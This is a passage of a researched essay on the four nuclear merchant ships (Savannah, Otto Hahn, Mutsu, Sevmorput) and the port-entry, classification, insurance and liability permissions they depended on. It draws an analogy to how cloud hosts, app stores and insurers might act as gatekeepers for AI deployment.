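# Port access, liability and insurance in the failure of nuclear merchant ships, and what they suggest for controlling AI deployment

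## Four nuclear merchant ships and the permissions they needed

A nuclear merchant ship is a civilian cargo or passenger ship powered by a nuclear reactor. There have been four: the American *Savannah*, the West German *Otto Hahn*, the Japanese *Mutsu* and the Soviet, later Russian, *Sevmorput*. *Savannah* entered service in 1962, and *Sevmorput* made its last voyages in 2023. The ships could cross open ocean under nuclear power, but no shipping company ever ordered a fleet. Navies adopted nuclear propulsion more widely, for submarines and aircraft carriers, and the Soviet Union and Russia have run about a dozen nuclear icebreakers since 1959.

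All four merchant ships used pressurised water reactors, the most common type in power stations on land. Fission in the uranium fuel heats water, which is kept under high pressure so that it stays liquid. Heat from this water passes through metal tubes and boils water in a separate circuit, and the steam turns a turbine that drives the propeller. Nuclear power appeals to shipowners because a ship can run at high power for a long time without refuelling. According to *A Review of Maritime Nuclear Reactor Systems* (Holbert, 2025), *Savannah* travelled about 330,000 miles on its first load of fuel. The drawback is weight. Radiation shielding made up more than 70% of the mass of *Mutsu*'s reactor plant, and a nuclear ship also needs a steel containment vessel around the reactor and a structure in the hull to absorb collisions.

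### The ships and their record

The basic data, most of them from Holbert, are these:

| Ship | Country | Type | Reactor power (thermal megawatts) | Speed (knots) | Years under nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Savannah* | United States | Passengers and cargo | 70, later 80 | 21 | 1962–1970 |
| *Otto Hahn* | West Germany | Ore carrier and research ship | 38 | 17 | 1968–1979 |
| *Mutsu* | Japan | Cargo ship, in practice a test ship | 36 | 17 | 1974, 1990–1991 |
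| *Sevmorput* | Soviet Union, Russia | Icebreaking carrier of barges and containers | 135 | 20.8 | 1988–2007, 2016–2023, with gaps |

A large power-station reactor produces around 3,000 thermal megawatts, so these were small machines.

*Savannah* was part of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to promote civilian uses of nuclear energy. It had passenger cabins and a gallery where passengers could watch the reactor operators. Nobody expected it to make money, since a tanker or an ore carrier would have been a better commercial choice. It called at 32 American ports and 45 foreign ones, in 26 countries. Early on, a pay dispute between deck officers and engineers stopped it for about a year, and the government had to find a new operating company and train a new crew. From 1965 it carried only cargo, and it left service in 1970. Contractors finished dismantling the nuclear plant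 in November 2024, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) expected the ship's nuclear licence to end in early 2026.

*Otto Hahn* carried ore but was mainly a floating laboratory, with a large research staff on board. Holbert notes, citing an observation from 1970, that treaties kept West Germany and Japan from building nuclear warships. Unlike the United States, they could therefore gain experience with marine reactors only from civilian vessels. *Otto Hahn* made its first nuclear voyage in October 1968. After the reactor shut down in 1979, the owners removed the nuclear plant, fitted a diesel engine and returned the ship to service.

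*Mutsu* had the most troubled history of the four ships. Radiation escaped through its shielding during its first sea trial in 1974, and it did no useful work under nuclear power until 1990. On test voyages in 1990 and 1991, it reached the waters off Hawaii, Fiji and Kamchatka. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum reports that the ship travelled about 83,000 km under nuclear power and that its reactor ran for the equivalent of 2,252 hours at full output. The Nippon Foundation reports 81,860 km and 3,508 hours of actual running, during which the reactor consumed about 3.2 kg of uranium-235 in place of about 4,000 tons of heavy oil. *Mutsu* never entered commercial service. Its reactor is now in a museum, and its hull became the diesel-powered research ship *Mirai*.

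The Soviet Union built *Sevmorput* as a working ship, unlike the other three, which were demonstrations. It could break ice and carry 74 barges of 300 tons each, which it could launch where a harbour was too shallow for the ship itself. *Nuclear powered Sevmorput to be retired* (Shaw, 2024) reports that in its last years the ship made subsidised voyages along Russia's Arctic coast with military and commercial cargo. Its operator, the state company Atomflot, decided to replace it with a conventionally fuelled ship. Atomflot's head, Leonid Irlitsa, told the trade outlet PortNews that suitable ships were already on the market. Atomflot also runs Russia's nuclear icebreakers, so unfamiliarity with reactors cannot explain the choice.

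The best contemporary account of the first two ships is Higson (1971), *Report on the Proceedings of a Symposium on Nuclear Ships*, by an Australian Atomic Energy Commission official who attended a conference in Hamburg in May 1971. Higson recorded that *Savannah* sailed 454,675 miles in eight years with a reactor availability of 99%. Availability ordinarily means the share of time a machine is ready to run when its operators want it. According to the European Nuclear Society, *Otto Hahn* had covered 642,000 nautical miles and carried 776,000 tonnes of freight by the end of 1978.

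The reactors also coped with sudden changes in power, which power stations mostly don't need to make. *Savannah*'s plant could go from 20% to 85% load in ten seconds. During docking, the demand on *Otto Hahn*'s reactor often swung between 10% and 70% within a few minutes, and its operators reported satisfactory handling even in heavy seas. Higson concluded from the two ships that nuclear merchant ships could run safely and reliably in scheduled service.

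There are reasons not to read too much into this. The 99% describes the reactor, not the ship, which lay idle for a year because of a pay dispute and spent about two months in dock for its 1968 refuelling and related maintenance. Pumps failed on both vessels when water or air leaked into their electrical windings. *Savannah* needed a new main feed pump, a new radiation monitoring system and a complete overhaul of its control rod machinery. It had also sailed without an emergency cooling system, which American regulators had come to require by 1971. At service speed, the distances covered come to something like 110 days of steaming a year for *Savannah* and 150 for *Otto Hahn*, which is respectable but less than a busy merchant ship would do. *Otto Hahn* averaged about 76,000 tonnes of freight a year, a handful of full loads for a ship of its size.

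Higson cautioned that nobody had yet built a nuclear ship, or a ship's reactor, of commercial design and size. The record therefore supports the claim that a reactor could drive a merchant ship for years without a serious accident, but it doesn't show whether an owner could have run such a ship at a profit.

### The fleet that forecasters expected

*The Rijeka Draft of a Convention on the Liability of Operators* (Handrlica, 2019), a legal history of the first attempt at a treaty on nuclear ships, reports that a working group of the US Academy of Sciences predicted about 300 nuclear-powered ships by 1970. The group made this prediction in 1959, the year *Savannah* was launched. Handrlica's wording does not separate merchant ships from warships. If the group counted submarines, its forecast was much more reasonable than it now looks, because navies were adding them quickly. As a forecast of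 merchant ships, it was far too high, since non-communist countries had operated only two by 1971.

Some people in the industry remained hopeful, and around 1971 a committee of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum forecast that shipyards would build 280 nuclear merchant ships by 2000. The committee called this a "bold projection", and Higson cited it alongside a British government study that found no prospect of nuclear ships competing on cost. In 2000 the only nuclear merchant ship left was *Sevmorput*, which was waiting in Murmansk for new fuel.

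The forecasters may have been wrong about costs, oil prices or what shipowners wanted, so the gap between 280 and one does not measure what obstruction did to the industry. The forecasts do show that governments and shipbuilders took the prospect seriously enough to plan for it, and part of the planning concerned permissions. The Maritime Administration, the government agency that owns the ship, lists the project's primary purposes on its *Nuclear Ship Savannah* page. They include developing the arrangements for liability, insurance, port security and emergency response that later nuclear ships would need. The agency also writes that the ship met all its objectives "very satisfactorily".

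Higson, writing just after *Savannah* stopped sailing, disagreed. He wrote that the main purpose of running nuclear merchant ships had been to establish international acceptance and clarify the insurance position, and that this had happened only to a limited extent because governments and insurers treated each ship as a special case. His judgement is more believable on this point because he had no project of his own to defend, and *Otto Hahn*'s operators were still negotiating access to foreign harbours one government at a time when he wrote.

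By 1979 some engineers argued that permissions were the main obstacle. Holbert cites two, Winall and Esleeck, who wrote that the problems were port entry, insurance or indemnification, and the costs of starting up and of building the first ship of a kind, rather than technology or economics. But those costs are themselves an economic problem, so it is hard to separate permissions from economics as explanations.

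### What a merchant ship needs before it can trade

An oil-fired cargo ship also needs permissions, though its owner rarely has to think of them that way. It must be registered in a country, called its flag state, whose law governs it on the high seas. The flag state sets the ship's safety standards and issues its certificates. For a nuclear ship, the flag state is also the licensing state, which authorises the operation of the reactor. The US Atomic Energy Commission issued *Savannah* a commercial operating licence, numbered NS-1, in 1965.

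The ship also needs the approval of a classification society, a private technical body such as the American Bureau of Shipping or France's Bureau Veritas. These societies publish rules for hulls and machinery, and inspect ships during construction and throughout their service. Flag states delegate much of their own inspection work to them. Some reactor inspections would require a long stay in port and might be practicable only when the ship refuelled, perhaps once every four years. In 1971 the rules for such inspections still needed work.

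Merchant ships also need insurance, which usually comes in two parts. Hull insurance pays the owner for damage to the ship itself. Liability insurance covers harm to others, such as injured crew or the owners of a damaged pier, and comes mostly from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. These clubs are mutual insurers, owned by the shipowners they cover, who share one another's losses. *Savannah* bought ordinary cover of both kinds and had an excellent claims record. Damage from the reactor had to be dealt with separately, and the potential sums were far larger.

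Finally, a merchant ship needs a port at each end of the voyage. The country whose port a foreign ship is bound for is called the port state. Ports normally admit merchant ships, but because a harbour lies within a country's territory, its government can set conditions on entry or refuse it.

These requirements depend on one another. An insurer will generally want to see that a ship is in class, and a port may want to see that it has insurance, so an owner who loses one permission can quickly lose others. The parties that grant these permissions are gatekeepers. A gatekeeper can block an activity by withholding a service or permission that the activity needs, even though it is neither the wrongdoer nor the party that runs the risk. For example, a classification society that withholds a certificate from a ship with a cracked hull makes the ship very hard to use without punishing its owner.

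A chokepoint is a service or permission that an activity cannot easily do without and that few parties control. The flag is a weak chokepoint for an ordinary ship, because dozens of countries run registers and an owner who dislikes one can move to another. Ports are also a weak chokepoint for a tramp ship, which picks up cargo wherever it finds it and has thousands of ports to choose from, but they are a stronger one for a container line on a fixed route, because its customers' goods are going to particular places. Higson thought nuclear power was most likely to pay on container ships making long hauls, such as Australia to Europe, so a few refusals could do the most harm to the most promising kind of nuclear ship.

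### How an AI model reaches its users

An AI model also passes through other companies before it reaches the public. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that uses them to answer questions. Deployment means making the system available to people outside the team that built it. In the most familiar arrangement, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or, very often, on computers rented from a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet through a website, a phone app or a programming interface. The developer may also sell access through other companies. A cloud company can offer the model to its business customers, and a software firm can build it into a product whose users may not know which model they are using. A phone app usually has to go through Apple's or Google's app store as well. In all these cases the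 weights stay on a server controlled by an identifiable company, which can change the service or switch it off.

The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, copy it, alter it and run it on their own or rented machines, subject to a licence that may be difficult to enforce. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so many users will use a cloud host, but smaller models run on an office computer. A website that distributes the files can take them down, but neither it nor the developer can retrieve the copies that people already have.

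Cloud hosts, app stores and insurers might therefore be able to restrict risky AI systems in roughly the way ports and insurers restricted nuclear ships. They could require test results, security measures or proof of insurance, and refuse service to developers who do not comply. The main questions are whether they have enough control to enforce these conditions, whether they would choose to use it, and whether they would apply it to the right systems. The four ships are useful evidence only to the extent that permissions, rather than the price of reactors and oil, determined what happened to them. This section begins with harbours, where a government could turn away a ship that another government had already declared safe.

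## How ports decided whether to admit a nuclear ship

### The right to refuse entry

International law gives merchant ships no general right to enter a foreign port. Ports are internal waters, which lie on the landward side of the coastline, and a state has the same authority there as it has on land. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that a coastal state may regulate access to its ports. Foreign merchant ships usually get in because trade suits both sides and because many commercial treaties promise access. A 1923 convention signed in Geneva also obliges its members to treat one another's ships equally in their ports.

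Ships have a stronger right to sail past a country than to enter its ports. In the territorial sea, a belt now up to 12 nautical miles wide, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage. They may cross without asking permission as long as they don't threaten the coastal state's peace or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982 after *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn* had stopped using nuclear power, keeps this right for nuclear-powered ships. However, they must carry the documents and take the special precautions that international agreements require, and the coastal state can confine them to particular sea lanes. The convention leaves each state free to set conditions for entering its ports and to stop a ship that is about to break them.

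The law was less settled in the nuclear merchant ships' day. Higson reported from the 1971 Hamburg conference that governments could deny nuclear ships even peaceful passage and emergency access to ports, on the grounds of exceptional risk. Emergency access is an old custom that lets a ship in distress enter the nearest harbour. But if a nuclear ship is in distress because of its reactor, the harbour has a strong reason to keep it out.

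The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) is the treaty that deals most directly with nuclear ships. Its 1960 version was the first with a chapter on them, and the 1974 version, which is still in force, has a similar chapter VIII. The flag state must ensure that the ship poses "no unreasonable radiation or other nuclear hazards" at sea or in port, a rule that South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces in a schedule. The flag state must also give a safety assessment to the countries that the ship intends to visit, early enough for them to evaluate it. The port state may subject the ship to special control before and during the visit, to check that its nuclear safety certificate is valid and that it creates no unreasonable hazard.

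A nuclear ship is in a weaker position than an oil-fired one. Port inspectors generally have to accept an oil-fired ship's valid certificates unless they have clear grounds for doubt, but a port state can form its own view of a nuclear ship's reactor even if the ship has a valid certificate. Chapter VIII contains no test of what is unreasonable, so two careful governments could read the same assessment and reach opposite decisions.

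### A port call, step by step

The agent for an oil-fired ship tells the port a few days ahead that the ship is coming. For the nuclear ships *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn*, one government usually asked another for permission to visit. Handrlica notes that *Savannah*'s operating budget had to cover a separate shore organisation to negotiate port visits. A fleet could have spread that cost over many ships, but each new country would still have required a new negotiation.

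If the port state was willing to admit the ship, the two governments then settled the terms, often in a treaty. The treaty set out who would pay for nuclear damage, the maximum they would pay, and which country's courts would hear the claims. By 1971 West Germany had proposed draft agreements of this kind to several countries, including Australia.

The port state's experts also had to study the safety assessment, a document approved by the flag state that described the ship and its nuclear plant and how they would behave in normal running and in accidents. For the early ships, this required judgement. *Otto Hahn*'s designers, for example, had dealt with emergency cooling by arguing that a failure of the reactor's main cooling circuit was not credible. The collision barriers on *Savannah* and *Mutsu* were designed for a collision with a T2 tanker, an American ship type from the Second World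 War. Higson thought that this might be inadequate now that many ships were larger and faster. He added that no practical structure could protect a reactor from a high-speed collision with the largest ships afloat, so the safety case had to rest on such collisions being unlikely. Their likelihood depended partly on the harbour's traffic, which the port state knew better than the flag state did.

The port next had to decide where to berth the ship and how to respond to an emergency. It could choose a berth away from housing and keep tugs ready to tow the ship to a remote anchorage. Participants at the Hamburg conference agreed that such measures were important but did not discuss them in detail. Some were uneasy at the suggestion that a host country might demand absolute control of a nuclear ship in an emergency. The German hosts moored *Otto Hahn* in the middle of Hamburg's docks and held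 a reception on board, which Higson called a public relations exercise. During a visit, the port state could inspect the ship's certificate and measure radiation around the ship.

Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), which is responsible for ship safety, set out a present-day version of the procedure in its guidance *MGN 679 (M) Nuclear Ships* (2022). The operator must submit the safety assessment and voyage plan at least 12 months before the ship reaches British waters, and the authorities need further information before it berths. British rules on radiation emergencies also apply if anyone is to do work involving radiation while the ship is alongside and the radioactive material on board exceeds set thresholds. These rules require a hazard evaluation, an assessment and report of the possible consequences, and separate emergency plans for the ship and the surrounding area. A nuclear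 ship that needs repairs out of the water may also require a nuclear site licence, the kind that a nuclear power station holds. The MCA had never dealt with a commercial nuclear ship when it wrote the guidance, and it expects to settle many questions case by case.

Twelve months' notice would rule out tramp shipping, because owners often arrange a cargo only weeks before loading. A container line with a published schedule could meet the requirement more easily, particularly if the authorities accepted one assessment for repeated calls. Container services, which a refusal would hurt most, are therefore also the best able to plan years ahead for permission.

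The industry disliked the procedure from the start. Speakers at Hamburg wanted to end intergovernmental agreements and the detailed technical evaluation of each ship, and several said that safety requirements were already holding nuclear shipping back unnecessarily. Higson replied that two non-commercial ships had not provided enough experience to justify this. He said ports could relax their rules once ships were standardised enough for an evaluation of one to count for the next. He had a good case, but his condition was hard for the industry to meet, because ships become standardised when owners order them in series, and owners were unlikely to order a series of ships that needed separate permission in every country.

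### The agreements for *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn*

The United States signed its first agreement for *Savannah* with Greece in June 1962 and later signed similar ones with other countries, which lawyers came to call the Savannah Agreements. They worked well enough, though it helped that *Savannah* served American diplomacy, so a government friendly to the United States would have found it awkward to turn the ship away.

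West Germany's first agreement was with the Netherlands, on 28 October 1968, the month *Otto Hahn* made its first nuclear voyage. Handrlica lists four more agreements: Liberia in May 1970, Portugal in January 1971, Argentina in May 1971 and Brazil in June 1972. The agreements differed most on which courts would hear claims. The Dutch agreement sent all claims to the regional court in The Hague, while the Liberian one let claimants choose between the courts of the two countries. Both set a liability limit of 400 million marks. The agreements with Argentina and Brazil adopted the rules of the 1962 Brussels Convention, the treaty on liability for nuclear ships, which was not in force. Handrlica doesn't explain the differences. The Netherlands may have had more to bargain with, since it controlled Rotterdam and an accident there would have happened in a densely populated country.

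An agreement could take years to enter into force after it was signed. The Dutch government's treaty database shows that the *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Federal Republic* (1968) entered into force only on 18 March 1971, after parliament had approved it in 1970. The entry records no provisional application in the meantime. The wait for this one neighbouring country took up nearly two and a half years of the ship's nuclear career, which lasted less than eleven.

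Yet a treaty was not always necessary. In the late 1960s *Otto Hahn* called at ports in Morocco, Iran, Mauritania, Senegal and Togo without one, according to a 1970 issue of the *Nuclear Law Bulletin* cited by Handrlica. Several of these countries export phosphate or iron ore, the kind of cargo *Otto Hahn* was built to carry, so they had a commercial reason to admit it. They may also have had few nuclear specialists to raise objections. By the usual count, the ship visited 33 ports in 22 countries. If Handrlica's list of five agreements is complete, most of those countries admitted it on some simpler basis, such as a single permission or an exchange of letters.

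Histories of *Otto Hahn* often say that some ports and the Suez Canal refused it, but neither Handrlica nor Higson names a port or canal that did, although both discuss the ship's access to foreign waters. War closed the Suez Canal to all shipping from June 1967 to June 1975, so a refusal there could have affected the ship only in its last four years. The closest Higson comes to describing a refusal is Genoa, where the ship's supporters tried to press the Italian government into accepting a visit at short notice in 1971.

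Firm evidence of refusals is hard to find because a government that doesn't want a nuclear ship can leave the draft agreement unsigned instead of refusing it. Australia received a German draft by 1971 and is not among the five countries on Handrlica's list. An owner planning a container route from Europe to Australia would have found this as discouraging as a formal ban. The number of ports that *Otto Hahn* reached is therefore poor evidence about the ports that its operators never seriously asked to enter or never heard back from.

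Handrlica points out that the Brussels Convention left entry to the governments concerned, so a port state could have ratified it and still turned a nuclear ship away. German delegates at Hamburg nevertheless hoped that wider ratification would reduce the need for separate agreements. This was reasonable, because much of these agreements dealt with liability, and a treaty in force would have left governments with less to negotiate.

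### *Mutsu* and its home port

In 1960 William Thornton, an American naval commander, wondered whether ports would welcome nuclear ships or the ships would sail the seas for ever like the Flying Dutchman. *Mutsu*, which was shut out of its home port, came closest to that fate.

The ship's base was Ominato, on Mutsu Bay in the north of Japan's main island. Scallop fishermen there feared that even a rumour of contamination would make their catch impossible to sell. In 1971 the ship's developers expected to begin sea trials early in 1973. Local opposition helped delay the trials until late summer 1974, and the operators agreed to start the reactor far out in the Pacific instead of in the bay. Fishing boats surrounded the ship to keep it in port. It left on 26 August, when rough weather had weakened the blockade, and the crew started the reactor two days later.

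On 1 September, with the reactor at little more than 1% of full power, instruments detected radiation above the shield. Neutrons were escaping through a gap between the reactor vessel and the shielding around it. The crew reportedly tried to plug the leak with boiled rice mixed with boron, an element that absorbs neutrons. The leak was small and injured nobody. The running reactor had leaked radiation, which stops when the reactor shuts down, and not radioactive material that could have drifted into the bay and settled in the scallops. This distinction mattered a great deal to engineers but little to fishermen, whom officials had assured that the ship was safe and whose customers would read about a leak in the newspapers.

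The fishermen refused to let *Mutsu* return, and it stayed at sea for about six weeks. In mid-October the national government agreed with the prefecture, the city and the fishing cooperatives that the ship could come back to Ominato with its reactor shut down. In return, the government promised to pay compensation, choose a new home port within six months and remove the ship within two and a half years.

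It missed both deadlines. No other port would accept the ship until four years later, when Sasebo, a naval and shipbuilding city at the other end of Japan, took it in for repairs. Sasebo's main shipyard was in financial trouble and needed the work. *Mutsu* still met protests there and had to keep its reactor shut down. Workers rebuilt the shielding, and in 1982 the ship returned to Ominato, the port the government had promised to remove it from. The government then built a new harbour for it nearby at Sekinehama, on the open coast. *Mutsu* moved there in 1988 and resumed its power tests in 1990.

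Sixteen years passed between the leak and those tests. Rebuilding the shield took only a few of them, and much of the rest went on finding somewhere to put the ship. Of the four ships, *Mutsu* is therefore the clearest case of harbour access causing serious delay. But it is an unusual case, because the refusal followed a real fault on the ship's first trial, and *Mutsu* was a test vessel with no cargo service to lose. Japan was also both flag state and port state, and its government wanted the ship in harbour, so the dispute did not depend on the law of port entry. A few thousand people with fishing boats and local political support had no formal power to refuse a national project, but they could make it too difficult to proceed without their agreement.

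*Sevmorput* seems to have met similar resistance at home. According to press reports and later histories, four ports in the Soviet Far East (Vladivostok, Nakhodka, Vostochny and Magadan) turned the new ship away in early 1989, when residents and dockworkers objected to having a reactor in the harbour. Vladivostok reportedly relented in March. The reports are plausible, because the Chernobyl accident had happened three years earlier and local protest had become possible in the Soviet Union. But they are less well supported than the history of *Otto Hahn*'s agreements, which can be checked against published treaties, and the order of events at each port is uncertain. If the reports are right, the ship's troubles began in Soviet ports, where no foreign government had a say. *Sevmorput* still worked for much of the next three decades, mainly on Russia's Arctic routes.

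### The 1981 safety code

By the late 1970s, governments were trying to replace separate judgements with a common standard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted one, the *Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships*, in November 1981. The resolution introducing the code referred to an "expected increase" in nuclear merchant ships, although *Otto Hahn* had shut down its reactor two years earlier.

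The code covers a ship's whole life, from design and construction to disposal. It classifies equipment by its importance for safety, sets criteria for collision protection, grounding, radiation exposure and waste, and suggests what the safety assessment should contain. Its approach is defence in depth, in which independent safety systems back up one another so that a single failure does not lead to an accident. If many flag states had followed the code, a port state could have checked a new ship against a known standard instead of starting afresh.

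IMO's safety code for nuclear merchant ships is only a guide. The *Explanatory Note* to Britain's 2022 regulations on nuclear ships points out that the code is not part of SOLAS, which does not make it mandatory, although IMO invited governments to put it into national law. Few did, because there were hardly any ships to apply it to. Britain did so with the 2022 regulations, 41 years after the code appeared.

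The code applies only to ships with pressurised water reactors and is structured around them. A whole chapter covers the "nuclear steam supply system", and other provisions cover the boundary that holds the reactor's water under pressure and the accident in which that water escapes. Some of the reactors companies now propose for ships use molten salt or liquid metal coolant at close to atmospheric pressure. Others might produce electricity for motors instead of steam for a turbine that drives the propeller. The designer of a ship without high-pressure water can't show compliance with rules about it, and a regulator can't easily say what should replace them. IACS (2026), the association of the leading classification societies, adds that the code does not reflect digital controls, cyber security or what ports now expect on safety and security.

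In April 2025, South Korea and the United States argued for rewriting the safety code for nuclear merchant ships, together with bodies representing classification societies, shipowners, naval architects, transport workers and the nuclear transport industry. Their submission to IMO, *Revision of the Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships* (2025), called the code outdated and a barrier to new technology. They wanted rules that set safety goals and leave designers to show how their reactor meets them.

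The submission also claims that merchant ships don't use pressurised water reactors internationally "primarily" because such reactors need large emergency planning zones, which prevent commercial insurance and port access. An emergency planning zone is the area around a reactor where the authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people. In the United States, the inner zone around a large power station has traditionally reached about ten miles. A zone that size around a harbour could cover most of a city. The sponsors argue that a low-pressure reactor would need only a small zone, so ports and insurers would have less to fear. Some designs would also run longer between refuellings, or never refuel, and so keep spent fuel out of ports.

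The mechanism is believable for future ships, but the sponsors offered no evidence that it was the main reason in the past. *Savannah*, which had a pressurised water reactor, visited 45 foreign ports. A ship's reactor is far smaller than a power station's, so regulators might not require the same zone for it. Several of the sponsors represent industries that would gain from new reactors, so they benefit from an explanation that blames the old ones.

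IBJ's *Major milestone for nuclear-powered ships as IMO agrees outdated regulations revision* (2025) reports that IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in June 2025 to begin revising the Code of Safety. The committee gave the work to its sub-committee on ship design. The Netherlands, whose port of Rotterdam would be an obvious destination for nuclear ships, proposed a timeline in its *Roadmap for the revision of the Code of Safety* (2026). According to Bureau Veritas, the sub-committee settled a plan in January 2026 and the safety committee endorsed it in May. The timetable in IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026* (2026) schedules the sub-committee to finish the new code in 2030 and the safety committee to adopt it that year, along with changes to chapter VIII of SOLAS.

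The revision of the code may take longer than planned. *IMO advances plan to update regulations for nuclear ships* (Air Freight News, 2026) reported that delegates at the January meeting held diverse views on how to revise it. Amendments to SOLAS also usually take at least another year and a half to come into force. South Korea, the United States and their co-sponsors expected the first suitable reactors to be on the market by about 2030. A ship built on that schedule would probably have to get its first port permissions under the old code, with each government deciding how to treat the parts that don't fit.

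### Port studies and design approvals in 2026

Several ports have begun to consider how they would handle a request from a nuclear ship. The most concrete study, published in June 2026, considered a hypothetical call at Rotterdam by a nuclear-powered Maersk feeder, a smaller container ship that links a large port with lesser ones. It was written by the Port of Rotterdam Authority, the shipping company Maersk, the classification society Lloyd's Register and Core Power, a British start-up that develops nuclear power for use at sea. They concluded that the main obstacles lie in regulation, governance, risk management and public acceptance, and "are not technical", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Report looks into next steps for port calls for nuclear-powered ships* (2026).

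Core Power's business depends on that conclusion being right, and the study's design made it likely to reach that conclusion. NEI Magazine describes the study as a 24-page desktop exercise. It assumed a ship, a way of operating it and a type of port call, and then worked out what the port would need. A study that takes a working reactor as given will tend to find that the remaining problems are administrative. The study did acknowledge its limits, and Marine Link's *Rotterdam Study Outlines Port Calls for Nuclear-Powered Commercial Vessels* (2026) notes that it is neither a licensing assessment nor a final safety case. Maersk said that taking part did not mean it had decided to pursue nuclear propulsion.

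According to the report, Rotterdam could build on the methods large ports already use for explosive and toxic cargoes to judge risk, restrict traffic and plan for accidents. These were a credible starting point for nuclear ships, provided that the port added nuclear expertise and that national and international bodies gave guidance. Before routine calls could begin, the port would also need arrangements for security, emergencies, liability and insurance. The report recommends that ports manage the perception of risk by "engineering logic" instead of misconceptions. At Mutsu Bay, however, the engineers' better understanding of what had leaked did not get the ship back into harbour any sooner.

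In October the British Ports Association and Lloyd's Register published advice for ports in general. World Nuclear News' *Preparations for advanced nuclear at ports should begin now, study concludes* (2026) describes the levels of readiness they proposed. A "nuclear-aware" port can assess an enquiry and knows which authorities to contact. The higher levels are "nuclear-ready", "nuclear-enabled" and, finally, nuclear energy hub. Like the Rotterdam group, they recommended adding nuclear ships to existing safety systems and listed liability, insurance, emergency preparedness and public confidence among the main barriers. Much of the report, however, is about small reactors that would supply ports with electricity. A port might well want its own reactor and still hesitate to admit nuclear ships, because it would know who ran the reactor and which regulator inspected it but might not know this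 about a visiting ship.

Since September, Lloyd's Register and Maersk have been working with the ports of Charleston in South Carolina and Felixstowe in England on the security requirements for nuclear container ships crossing the Atlantic, according to World Nuclear News' *Project to consider trans-Atlantic nuclear-powered cargo ships* (2026). The crossings are theoretical, but a service between two ports would need the consent of only two governments, both of which already run nuclear navies and civilian nuclear regulators. Starting with a single route like this is probably more realistic than seeking a worldwide right of entry.

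The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, has a project called ATLAS (Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea), which brings the nuclear and maritime industries together to identify obstacles to civilian reactors at sea. It may lead to recommendations for changing the agency's safety standards and security guidance. The project was due to start in August, and Motorship's *Nuclear* page carried a picture of the launch on 2 September. IMO is a partner. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told a conference organised by Core Power in June that many ports had at first resisted ships fuelled by liquefied natural gas but later changed their minds (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear can play its part in decarbonising shipping, says IMO chief*, 2026). This precedent is only partly encouraging for the industry, because ports could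 watch growing numbers of gas-fuelled ships operate elsewhere before admitting them, whereas nobody is operating a nuclear merchant ship now.

Classification societies have moved faster than IMO. In November 2026 Lloyd's Register approved rules for nuclear-powered ships and offshore units that set safety goals without prescribing a type of reactor (Ship & Bunker, *LR Approves Rules to Support Nuclear Power Integration in Shipping*, 2026). In June it had given approval in principle to a 7,000-car carrier designed for the South Korean company Hyundai Glovis (World Nuclear News, *Lloyd's Register approves new rules for nuclear for maritime*, 2026). Lloyd's Register is writing rules, reviewing designs and co-writing the studies on how ports should prepare. It has relevant expertise for each task, but the studies are not independent of one another because it co-wrote them.

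An approval in principle means that a classification society has looked at an early design and found no fundamental reason why such a ship could not meet its rules. It helps the designer attract partners and go on to detailed drawings, but it does not authorise a shipyard to build the ship or anyone to run the reactor. Hyundai Glovis would still need full classification, a flag state willing to license the reactor, insurance, and the consent of the government at every port where the ship would load or unload cars.

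## Who would pay for a nuclear accident in a foreign port

Much of the negotiation between governments before a nuclear ship's visit was about money. If the reactor had an accident at the berth, a foreign company would owe compensation to people around the harbour.

This problem is smaller for a power station on land, because most of its potential victims live in the country that licensed it. They can sue in their own courts, and their government will be under pressure to pay. Handrlica points out that a flag state would feel much less pressure over an accident in a distant harbour. Governments can also put power stations far from large towns, whereas merchant ships have to go where the people and goods are.

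Under ordinary maritime law, these victims would usually have had to prove that somebody was negligent, which is hard when the evidence is inside a damaged reactor on a foreign ship. Shipowners could also cap their payments according to the ship's size. Under the formula in a 1957 convention, the cap for a ship of *Savannah*'s size would have been under $3 million. That might have been enough to repair a pier and compensate some injured dockworkers, but not to evacuate part of a city.

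Governments were writing special liability rules for nuclear power at the time, but only for reactors on land. West European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and a conference convened by the IAEA adopted the Vienna Convention in 1963. The Paris text excludes any reactor "comprised in any means of transport". The Vienna text excludes only reactors that power a ship or an aircraft, because engineers were then planning small reactors that a vehicle could carry to a disaster area to supply electricity. Neither convention covers a ship's propulsion reactor, and governments had agreed that ships needed a separate treaty.

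### From Rijeka to Brussels

The Comité Maritime International (CMI), a private association of maritime lawyers, made the first full attempt at liability rules when it met in Rijeka, Yugoslavia, in September 1959. Its Rijeka Draft made the ship's operator solely liable for nuclear damage, up to a limit, and required the operator to carry insurance. The lawyers left the limit blank because they could not agree on a figure. Proposals ranged from $100 million to $500 million. They agreed only that it had to be high enough to make nuclear ships acceptable in every port in the world, so the liability rules were meant from the start partly to get the ships into ports.

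In 1960 the IAEA convened a panel of experts to revise the draft. A diplomatic conference in Brussels failed to finish the work in April 1961, mainly because of disputes over which courts would hear claims and how to set up a compensation fund. The conference met again in May 1962 and adopted the Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Ships, usually called the Brussels Convention, on 25 May.

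### What the convention required

The *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships and Additional Protocol* (full English text in Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's official treaty series, 1968) makes the operator "absolutely liable" for nuclear damage, which lawyers now usually call strict liability. A claimant must prove that the ship's fuel or radioactive waste caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The operator is not liable if the accident was directly due to war or insurrection, but is still liable if a storm or earthquake caused it. A court can reduce or refuse payment to a person who caused their own injury on purpose.

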